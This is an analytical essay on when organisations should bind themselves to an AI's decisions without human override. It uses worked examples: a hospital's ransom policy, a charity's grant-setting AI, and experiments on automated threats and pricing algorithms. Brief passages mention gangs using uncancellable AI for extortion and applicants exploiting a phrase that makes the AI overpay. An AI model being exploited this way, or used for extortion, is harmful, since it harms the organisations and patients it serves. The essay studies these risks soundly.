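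Reputation can partly replace a binding rule. Suppose that the bank loses its credibility for one year if it cheats, and that it values next year's losses at 90% of this year's. Cheating on the zero target gains 8 now and loses 7.2 later, so the bank would cheat. It would keep to a target of about 0.2%, because the gain from cheating is then slightly smaller and no longer outweighs the later loss. A less patient bank could keep only to a higher target. More recently, *Monetary Policy without Commitment*, by Afrouzi, Halac and colleagues, calculated that a central bank's inability to commit causes a large loss of welfare compared with inflation targeting.

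### A hospital that cannot pay a ransom

The same logic applies to threats. Suppose that each year a criminal gang considers locking a hospital's records and demanding £5 million. Refusing would cost the hospital £20 million in lost records and cancelled treatment. A hospital that is free to choose will pay, because £5 million is less than £20 million. The gang knows this, so it attacks every year, and the hospital loses £5 million a year.

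Now suppose the hospital puts an AI in charge of its payments, tells it to refuse all ransoms and gives up the power to override it. (A fixed rule at the hospital's bank might do as well, but an AI could also detect a ransom disguised as an invoice.) If the gang still attacks with probability *q*, the hospital's average cost is 20*q* million pounds a year. Binding is better if 20*q* is less than 5, that is, if *q* is below 0.25. The hospital loses an average of £2 million a year if *q* is 0.1, but £8 million if *q* is 0.4, in which case it would have done better to keep paying.

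How far *q* falls depends on how likely the gang thinks the hospital is to break its promise. If an attack costs the gang £1 million, it is worthwhile whenever the chance of receiving the £5 million is above 20%. A promise that the gang expects the hospital to break 30% of the time would therefore not deter it. The promise is also hard to keep, because once an attack has happened, paying saves the hospital £15 million. A penalty for breaking the promise would have to be larger than that to make the hospital keep it.

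The hospital's policy will not deter some attackers. A gang that sends the same malicious software to thousands of organisations may never learn about the policy. Someone who wants to damage the hospital may even prefer a target that has to refuse.

A hospital that expects many attacks may not need a machine to make it refuse. Refusing once costs £15 million more than paying, but each later attack that the refusal deters saves £5 million. If a refusal would deter more than three later attacks, the hospital has a reason to refuse without binding itself, much as Barro and Gordon's central bank has a reason to protect its reputation.

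Attackers can bind themselves too. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* warns that AI systems able to make commitments could enable extortion and brinkmanship. The gang might set an AI to destroy the records at midnight unless the money arrives, with no way to call it off. If the hospital had also bound itself not to pay, it would lose £20 million and the gang would get nothing.

### Whether people believe an automated commitment

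In *Out of the Loop*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) tested whether automation makes a threat more believable. They asked British participants to imagine that Russia had invaded Estonia in 2030 and threatened to use a nuclear weapon if NATO attacked its forces there with missiles or aircraft. In one version Vladimir Putin would decide whether to launch, and in the other an AI would launch automatically, and British and American intelligence had confirmed that it was switched on.

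Among 800 members of the public, the automated threat raised participants' estimates of the chance of a launch by about 12 percentage points, and of an accidental launch by about 13. Under that threat, 20% strongly opposed crossing Putin's red line, compared with 11% under the other threat. A second study left out the statement that a computer would make the final decision. Participants still found the automated threat more believable, but it did not make them significantly more willing to back down.

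The result was different for 117 members of Parliament. They put the chance of a launch at about 39% in both versions, yet were about 9 percentage points less likely to support crossing the red line if the threat was automated. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have felt less certain about what a machine would do, or may have thought backing down would be easier to justify to voters. Survey answers are limited evidence of what governments would do in a crisis. The intelligence report also removed the doubt a real opponent would have about whether the system was on.

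In *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?*, Normann, Rulié and colleagues (2025) studied commitment in a market game with real payments. Pairs of participants repeatedly set prices for the same product. Computerised customers would pay up to 4 and bought from the cheaper seller. Some participants could hand their pricing to an algorithm for a whole game with no way to override it, while others could only get advice from it. The algorithm charged 4, dropped its price to 1 if the other seller undercut it, and returned to 4 once both had charged 1.

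| | Binding delegation | Advice they could override |
|---|---|---|
| Share who adopted the algorithm | 53% | 82% |
| Average estimate that the opponent had adopted it, when this was true | 81% | 59% |
| The same estimate, when it was false | 38% | 46% |
| Average market price in the last game | 2.7 | 2.2 |

Participants were much better at recognising an opponent who had bound themselves, even though nobody told them. When both sellers bound themselves, the price stayed at 4 throughout. But fewer people were willing to give up control, and after the first game both sellers had bound themselves in only about a quarter of the pairs. A third group, which had no algorithm, reached an average price of 3.1 in the last game. A commitment that works only when both sides make it may therefore achieve little if each is free to stay out. Its success would also have meant higher prices for customers.

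Binding delegation may make people behave better in some settings. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), a review, describes experiments in which people bargained more fairly through an agent they had programmed beforehand, and suggests that the agent kept them from reacting emotionally during the game.

### A generous director and an AI that is occasionally very wrong

Binding can also help when there is no opponent to influence. Suppose the hypothetical charity now lets its AI set the size of each grant. The AI's figure is right in 95% of cases, £10,000 too high in 2.5%, and £10,000 too low in the other 2.5%. The director notices every error but, out of generosity, always wants to give £3,000 more than the right amount.

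Large errors usually do disproportionate harm, so let the loss from an error be its square, in thousands of pounds. An error of £3,000 then counts as 9 and an error of £10,000 as 100. The average loss per grant depends on the arrangement:

- If the director never overrides the AI, the loss is 0.95 × 0 + 0.05 × 100 = 5.
- If the director is free to change any figure, every grant is £3,000 too high and the loss is 9.
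- If each override costs the director 20, the loss is 0.05 × (9 + 20) = 1.45.

The fee works because it deters the director from overriding the AI when it is right, but not when it is badly wrong. When the AI is right, the director would still like to add £3,000, but counts that gap as only 9, which is not worth paying 20 to correct. When the AI's figure is £10,000 too high, it is £7,000 above what the director wants, which counts as 49. When it is £10,000 too low, it is £13,000 below, which counts as 169. Both of these errors are worth paying 20 to correct.

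Any fee between 9 and 49 would have this effect. A fee of 8 would be worse than no fee, because the director would pay it every time and the average loss would be 17. The calculation also assumes that the fee is a real loss, such as hours of extra work. If the director instead paid the fee to another good cause, the total loss would be only 0.05 × 9 = 0.45.

The best arrangement changes with the size of the director's bias and of the AI's rare errors:

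| Director's bias | AI's rare error | Never override | Full discretion | Fee of 20 | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10 | 5 | 9 | 1.45 | Fee |
| 2 | 10 | 5 | 4 | 1.2 | Fee |
| 1 | 10 | 5 | 1 | 1.05 | Discretion |
| 5 | 10 | 5 | 25 | 45 | Never override |
| 3 | 5 | 1.25 | 9 | 1.35 | Never override |
| 3 | 20 | 20 | 9 | 1.45 | Fee |

If the only options are never overriding and full discretion, the better option changes at a bias of about 2.2, where the squared bias equals 5. With a bias of 3, it changes when the rare error reaches about 13.4, because 0.05 × 13.4² is about 9, the squared bias.

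In the row with a bias of 5, the fee fails. The director sees every correct figure as an error worth 25, so they pay the fee of 20 to change it, and the charity suffers from both the bias and the fee. John presents evidence in *When Commitment Fails* that people frequently choose the wrong commitment contract and are harmed by it, because they misjudge how strong their temptation is. A director who thinks their bias is 3 when it is 5 would make that mistake.

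### How to design an escape clause

The fee acts as an escape clause. *Why Do Institutions Matter?* (Lohmann, 2003) describes how hard it is to design one for a central bank. Politicians may tell the bank to keep inflation at 2% unless circumstances justify a different rate, but they may then decide that an approaching election justifies one.

In Lohmann's model, politicians appoint a central banker who dislikes inflation more than they do, and they can overrule or dismiss the banker only by accepting political damage. In an emergency large enough that they would accept it, the banker gives way just enough to avoid dismissal. Politicians therefore get some flexibility without ever suffering the damage. The charity's AI does not adjust its figures to avoid an override, so the director has to pay the fee for every override. Developers could train an AI to give way when an override was likely,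 but people might then learn to threaten overrides to get what they wanted.

A charity could avoid the fee if outsiders could check when the AI had made a large error, because the contract could allow overrides in those cases. The average loss would then fall to 0.45. In *Commitment vs. Flexibility*, Amador, Werning and Angeletos (2006) studied the harder case where only the decision-maker has the new information. Their model concerns someone who wants to save for retirement but will be tempted to spend, and who may also discover a good reason to spend more this year that nobody else can verify.

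Removing all choice would waste that information. Amador and colleagues found that the best arrangement always sets a minimum level of saving, and that under certain conditions it leaves people free to save any amount above that. People should have less freedom when their temptation to spend is strong and their needs do not vary much. The researchers suggest that a cap on government spending could work the same way when officials value spending more than citizens do.

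The charity could let its director reduce grants but never increase them. The director would correct the AI's overpayments, leaving those grants £3,000 too high, but could not correct its underpayments. The average loss would be 0.025 × 9 + 0.025 × 100, or about 2.7. In this example, that is a larger loss than with the fee but a much smaller one than with full discretion or no overrides, and the charity would not have to guess the right fee. European trading rules similarly make it easier to restrain a program than to loosen its limits.

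Escape clauses are more dangerous for the hospital because its attackers can see them. If the hospital may pay when patients' lives are at risk, the gang has a reason to attack the intensive care unit. Under the earlier assumptions, attacks become profitable again if the clause leads to payment in more than one in five. A clause that improves accuracy can therefore remove the deterrence that made binding worthwhile.

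### Whether anyone is still checking

The charity example assumes that the director examines every grant and that doing so takes no time or effort. In practice, someone who finds nothing wrong in 19 grants out of 20 may stop looking. Checking also takes time, and if that time is worth more than 3.55 per grant in the example's units, the charity would do better to forbid overrides and save the director the work.

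*The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) models this problem in an organisation that has to choose a project. An AI sometimes identifies the best one, and a human may find a good one by working at it. If the AI has the final say, the human's work matters only when the AI finds nothing, so the human has less reason to make an effort.

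In one illustration that fits the model, the AI finds the best project half the time, and the human's favourite project is worth 80% as much to the organisation. The human finds that favourite 75% of the time with the final say but only 50% of the time without it. If the best project is worth 1, human control is worth 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.725, and AI control is worth 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.7. If the human had worked as hard without the final say as with it, AI control would have been worth 0.8.

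The organisation might therefore leave a human in charge even though the AI's choices fit the organisation's interests better. Athey and colleagues add that the organisation might even prefer a less reliable AI, to keep the human working. But once the AI finds the best project at least 80% of the time, it should have the final say however hard the human works. As AI improves, it will reach that point on more tasks, leaving less reason to keep humans in charge merely to motivate them.

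### Conditions for binding

A strict promise never to override is most likely to be worthwhile if:

- the people it is meant to influence can see it and believe it
- the human who would otherwise decide has a large bias
- the machine's rare errors are limited in size
- opponents cannot exploit the machine
- someone has agreed to pay for the harm it does

The visibility of a commitment matters most when the aim is to change other people's behaviour. A director worried only about their own generosity could bind themselves in private. A secret commitment would be worse than none for the hospital, because the gang would still attack and the hospital could no longer pay.

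Even a published commitment may not convince anyone. *Conditional Recall* (2025) notes that agents can in theory commit themselves by showing each other their source code. This fails if the other side cannot inspect all the code or if someone can change it afterwards. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) points out that a user may be able to shut down an agent even if developers have modified it so that it must take a certain action. A gang that thinks the hospital can unplug its AI will not believe the commitment, however the AI was trained. The hospital would need to show that no payment could go out without the AI, and that staff could not replace it quickly.

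Organisations should measure the human's bias and not just assume it, since a few of the bail judges did better than their algorithm.

A very large error can outweigh years of accurate decisions. If one grant in 1,000 were also £200,000 too high, that would add 40 (0.001 × 200²) to the average loss from never overriding. The charity could prevent most of this harm by capping every grant at £50,000 before it bound itself. Without such a cap, it should keep a way to stop the payments.

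People who exploit an AI's rare errors can make them common. Suppose applicants learn that a certain phrase makes the AI overpay by £10,000. Once large errors affect more than 9% of grants, never overriding the AI costs more than leaving the biased director with discretion. The trader who sold ether to Quoine's exchange at 250 times the market price did not have to plan the error, because the exchange's software had to buy at whatever price was left. A machine's past accuracy is therefore weak evidence of how it will perform after an announcement that nobody can correct it.

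Naming someone to pay for the harm also affects whether people bind themselves for good reasons. Suppose that refusing a ransom costs £20 million, of which £15 million falls on patients. The hospital then loses £5 million whether it pays or refuses, so it would gain from binding itself even if that prevented only one attack in ten. But the hospital and its patients together would lose an average of £18 million a year, instead of the £5 million they would lose if the hospital paid. A hospital that had to compensate its patients would have a reason to count the whole cost.

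These conditions are easier to meet for one narrow task. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) finds that a person should be willing to delegate every possible decision to an AI only if its values are almost perfectly aligned with theirs, or if the values match and the person totally trusts its beliefs. A charity might reasonably promise to follow an AI on grants of up to £20,000 without trusting it to choose the next director.

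### Delays, outside reviewers and published reasons

An organisation that doesn't meet these conditions can restrict overrides in other ways, such as by delaying them. If the hospital's payment rules could change only after 30 days' notice, it could not pay a ransom that was due in three days. It could still abandon the policy the following month if the policy was working badly. The gang might extend its deadline, but the hospital might have rebuilt many of its records by the time it could pay.

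Delay is dangerous when harm happens quickly. A trading firm like Knight Capital could be ruined if it had to wait a day to intervene. Such a firm could let anyone on duty stop the program immediately but require a day's notice to change the program's strategy or raise its limits.

A rule can also limit how often people use an escape clause. World Trade Organization rules let a country temporarily protect an industry from imports, but the country must then wait at least as long as the protection lasted before protecting that industry again. The economist Kyle Bagwell found that such a limit can make the negotiating governments better off on average. The charity could similarly allow its director one override every three months. The director would have a reason to save it for a large error, though two large errors might occur in the same month.

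Another option is to give the override to someone with less at stake. *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (2026) describes one arrangement in which an organisation fixes in advance which tasks an AI may carry out and a trusted third party handles the rest, and another in which a separate critic can veto the AI's actions but not replace them. An outside reviewer of the charity's grants might be unbiased but know less about the applicants. If the reviewer corrected only half of the AI's large errors, the average loss would be 0.025 × 100 = 2.5, which is worse than charging the director a fee. The reviewer might also become the new target for lobbying. For the hospital, a third party who could authorise payment would help only if the gang believed they would refuse.

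The organisation could also require a published reason for each override. Unlike a flat fee, this would discourage unjustified overrides more than justified ones. A director who can show that the AI counted an applicant's income twice loses little by publishing this, while one who merely wanted to be generous would be embarrassed. If the director lost 2 by making a justified override and 15 by making an unjustified one, the director would make only the justified ones, and the average loss would be 0.05 × (9 + 2) = 0.55.

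Explaining each exception works only if readers can tell good reasons from bad ones. Lohmann describes how Germany's central bank, the Bundesbank, announced a money supply target every year from 1973 and regularly missed it. It explained each miss to economists, banks and wage negotiators, who understood the reasons, so its reputation did not suffer. Ordinary voters can impose a much larger penalty but may punish a justified exception as severely as an unjustified one.

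People can also influence a decision without an override. *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty* (2026) proposes taking a weighted average of an AI's recommendation and one from a separate, validated process. If the charity gave equal weight to the AI's figure and the director's, the average loss would be 3.5, provided the director reported honestly. But a director who wanted to give £3,000 too much could ask for £6,000 too much and get the extra £3,000 after averaging. The second figure should therefore come from somebody with no stake in the result, or from a written formula.

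A company with good data can instead block only the overrides that seem likely to do harm. *Human Machine Interaction in Pricing* describes an experiment with this approach at the online retailer Zalando, where algorithms set most prices but staff can change them. The company used a profit forecast to identify products on which staff were likely to do badly, and blocked their changes to those prices. This is much easier for a retailer, which can soon see how a price affects sales, than for a court, which sees the results of only some of its decisions.
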